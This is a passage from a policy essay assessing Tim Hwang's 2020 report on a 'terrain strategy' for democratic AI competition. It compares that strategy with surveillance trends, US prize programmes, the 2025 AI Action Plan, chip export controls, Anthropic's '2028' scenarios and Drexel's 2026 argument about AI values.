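Surveillance has meanwhile continued to grow. Barez and colleagues describe China's Sharp Eyes programme, with more than 200 million cameras, and a police platform in Xinjiang that combines video, Wi-Fi and checkpoint data to flag people as risky. Their sources for both date from 2019, so they don't cover what has changed since Hwang wrote. They also cite a forecast that the global surveillance technology market will exceed $300 billion by 2028. If public knowledge of the technology's weaknesses has discouraged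 buyers, the effect has been too small to stop the market from growing.

### Surveillance in democracies

Barez and colleagues recommend nearly the same research as Hwang (privacy protection, interpretability and tools that help citizens resist surveillance), but they want it to protect people from their own governments, including democratic ones. France and Britain passed laws in 2015 and 2016 that allow bulk interception of communications. The Dutch government used a secret model to look for welfare fraud, and London's police used live facial recognition at protests. In the United States, Amazon's doorbell-camera business had more than 1,300 partnerships with police.

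Democracies still differ from autocracies, since courts and journalists can expose such programmes and sometimes stop them. But Dutch members of parliament learned of the welfare-fraud model only after leaks, and courts reviewed live facial recognition at protests only months after the police had deployed it, according to Barez and colleagues. The distinction between states that watch their citizens and states that don't is less clear than the terrain strategy requires.

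This matters most for the third research area. Barez and colleagues argue that even partial protection is worthwhile because it makes repression more expensive, and they cite the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor as cheap tools that shifted power towards citizens. But such tools work against any government. If a democracy funded ways to defeat facial recognition, people whom its own police want to identify could use them too, so its security agencies would have good reason to oppose the programme or keep the best results secret.

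Barez and colleagues also urge researchers to ensure that funding for these safeguards doesn't become a cover for economic and military competition, the motive Hwang puts first. If it did, a government could keep funding research that embarrasses its rivals while neglecting the safeguards that would limit its own surveillance.

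## How was the report received, and what did the United States do instead?

Hwang's report drew little published response, and nobody appears to have published a direct critique. Three CSET researchers, Andrew Imbrie, Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang, cited it in policy papers. Imbrie and Daniels already knew the work, as Hwang had thanked them for comments on drafts. An annual review of AI safety research for donors included two neutral sentences about the report in 2020.

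### What colleagues made of it

Imbrie's 2020 paper for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, recommends Hwang's report in a note as further reading on how the United States can compete in AI. The paper's own argument starts from advice that Andrew Marshall, an American defence strategist, gave the US Air Force in 1972. He advised it to expect a long competition with the Soviet Union, steer that competition towards lasting American advantages, and set American strengths against Soviet weaknesses.

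Imbrie sees allies as the main American strength. He counts US security guarantees with 52 countries, compared with five for Russia and one for China. He recommends that democracies work together to sharpen five "edges": hardware, data, talent, innovation and rule-setting. Hwang's techniques come under data, where Imbrie wants support for privacy-preserving ML, advanced simulation and one-shot learning (learning from a single example).

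Imbrie therefore accepts much of Hwang's research list but gives it a smaller role. Hwang starts with what democracies lack, while Imbrie starts with the advantages they have, including control over the equipment that makes advanced chips. A CSET memo by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, likewise recommends privacy-preserving ML and export controls on chipmaking equipment.

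Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, cite Hwang for the claim that data-hungry algorithms may favour authoritarian states, and again when they suggest supporting AI that depends less on centralised data. They also argue that a major innovation changes how much a country's existing assets are worth. Railways, for example, benefited countries that were rich in the materials for making steel. This theory helps to explain Hwang's terrain strategy, in which he proposes causing such a change on purpose.

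However, Daniels and Chang pay more attention to compute than to data. They report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they expect simulation to increase demand further.

They also worry that AI will tempt governments that aren't yet firmly authoritarian. More than 1.5 percent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police or informed for it, and automated surveillance would need far fewer people. Governments that aren't yet firmly authoritarian are a better target than China for Hwang's work against social control. Tools that make surveillance unreliable might not change Beijing's plans, but they could deter a poorer government that is still deciding whether to buy a surveillance system.

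### American programmes that look similar

Hwang had suggested that governments run public challenges to draw researchers to problems such as interpretability. In December 2021 the White House announced international challenges on "democracy-affirming" technologies, and the American and British governments announced joint prizes for privacy-enhancing technologies. Competing teams had to train models on data that stayed with separate organisations, either to detect financial crime or to forecast infections in a pandemic. The governments named the winners in March 2023.

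The prizes are the closest match to Hwang's proposal, since they brought democratic allies together to work on federated learning, one of the techniques he recommends. But the prize money was only about $1.6 million, a little over one percent of what the National AI Research Institutes received in fiscal 2023.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 overlaps with a different item on Hwang's list, interpretability. The plan calls for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, including a DARPA programme. The stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, whereas Hwang wanted interpretability mainly so that citizens would accept ML. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises the plan, whose full title begins "Winning the AI Race", for treating innovation as a zero-sum game.

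The plan departs from Hwang on fairness. It directs NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, and agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Hwang was concerned about models that learn to discriminate, but the plan includes no research programme on them.

The work on robustness could even undermine Hwang's third recommendation. A method that stops adversarial examples from fooling a military drone may also stop them from fooling a surveillance camera. Hwang saw some benefit in this, because ML would become safer for everyone, but a dissident trying to fool the camera would be worse off.

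None of these programmes is evidence that Hwang influenced policy. Interpretability and privacy had many other advocates, and governments had run prize competitions long before 2020. Some of the people he thanked for commenting on a draft did go into government. Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra joined the Biden White House in 2021, and Daniels also took a government post. But they did not necessarily agree with the report, and the government they joined put most of its effort into another policy.

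### Denying China chips

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. If that is right, CSET did help shape American policy on AI competition, but through its research on chips. Since 2020, its researchers had been publishing advice on how to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips.

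Qi shares Hwang's view of data but prefers export controls. In *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, Qi grants autocracies "an absolute advantage in data" but points out that major Chinese companies run most of their AI applications on foreign chips. Qi concludes that democracies should exploit that dependence, whereas Hwang would make the autocracies' data advantage less useful.

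A simple sum shows the difference. Suppose a country's strength in AI depended on its inputs like this:

*strength = a × data + b × compute + c × talent*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much each input matters with the methods in use. The terrain strategy is meant to reduce *a*. An export control reduces the amount of compute one country has, without changing any of the three numbers. Real inputs don't simply add up, but the sum shows how the two policies differ.

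Reducing *a* helps every country that is short of data, including authoritarian ones, whereas an export control applies to a chosen country from a chosen date. The control also needs constant enforcement and allies' cooperation, and a later administration can relax it. Research is slower and may fail, but a successful method doesn't need to be enforced.

The policies can also strengthen each other, because simulation and self-play need so much compute that they increase the harm a chip shortage does to a rival. Hwang had already set out most of the premises of this argument in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He predicted that rivalry over ML would largely take the form of rivalry over the compute supply chain, and that simulation learning and self-play would make compute more important. The 2020 terrain report, however, does not propose denying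 compute to anyone.

Chip controls also encourage China to develop AI that needs less computing power. Chinese companies' work on efficiency is in effect their own terrain strategy, aimed at the American advantage in hardware.

### Hwang's later work

Hwang returned to technological competition in 2022, when American policymakers were considering export controls for AI. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a CSET report he wrote with Emily Weinstein, studies earlier American efforts to keep satellite technology from rivals. It finds that export controls can reshape supply chains and slow a rival, but that a motivated rival will eventually get the technology. Controls work best when production is concentrated in a few places, and they become less effective as a cutting-edge product becomes ordinary.

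Advanced chips fit the first condition well, because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the most difficult parts and machines. Hwang and Weinstein still call the tactic "fundamentally limited" for AI, though they think even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. A terrain strategy could complement that delay over the longer term, but they do not make this connection in their introduction, and Hwang does not seem to have developed the 2020 proposal since.

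Other writers have reached similar or harsher conclusions about export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks back at CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A 2023 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that the October 2022 policy was a mistake because it used up American leverage and hurried China towards making its own chips. It proposed keeping China buying American chips so that Washington could cut off supplies when it needed to.

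### The argument in 2026

*2028* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the strongest recent case for chip controls. It sets out two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls, stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models, and promotes American AI at home and abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese laboratories nearly catch up while the Chinese government puts AI to use faster.

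Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario because Chinese laboratories compete with it for customers, but its evidence on hardware is substantial. According to an analysis of company plans that it cites, Huawei's chips would provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories also say that the shortage of chips is a main constraint.

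The evidence on enforcement is less encouraging for the policy. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic treats these as gaps that a determined government could close, but the history of CoCom suggests that new gaps would open.

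Data was central to Hwang's argument but plays little part in Anthropic's. Anthropic says that China has "plenty of data", along with excellent researchers and cheap energy, and that none of this matters without enough compute. It also denies that clever algorithms can replace chips, because laboratories need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Hwang's strategy relies on better methods making up for a missing input. Anthropic rejects this only for compute, so better methods might still make up for missing data, but its argument implies that making data less important would do little to change who leads.

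Anthropic and Hwang agree more about deployment. Anthropic fears that Beijing could make up for weaker models by spreading AI through its economy and security services more quickly, which is close to the second advantage Hwang attributes to authoritarian states. Anthropic wants to speed up adoption in democracies and export American systems, but it doesn't propose Hwang's solution, a research programme to make those systems more acceptable to the public.

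*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that Washington thinks too much about getting ahead and too little about what its AI should be for. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes three ways competition could determine which values AI carries. In the first, which he calls breakaway dominance, one country might gain such a large technical lead that its values spread with its power. Countries might also build values into the systems they sell. Or rivals might gradually agree on rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

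Drexel thinks breakaway dominance is unlikely because Chinese laboratories follow only months behind. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. Anthropic argues that a lead could last because AI now helps build its successors, so a country with more compute improves its AI faster and pulls further ahead. This is a serious possibility, since AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. But a lead would not determine what values the leading models have, so Drexel's criticism on that point holds even if Anthropic is right about compute.

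Drexel proposes a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI, modelled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics. Hwang had similarly urged democracies in 2020 to agree on "a unified vision" of AI that their citizens could accept and to organise research around it. Drexel's complaint that the United States still lacks such a vision suggests that this part of Hwang's proposal has not been carried out.

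Hwang mainly wants to change what ML requires, though, while Drexel is concerned with what finished systems permit or encourage. Drexel's main historical example also shows a risk in Hwang's strategy. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but the Chinese government rebuilt it at home into a system of surveillance and censorship. A government could likewise use research funded under the terrain strategy, such as a method for learning from fewer images, to recognise dissidents from a handful of photos.
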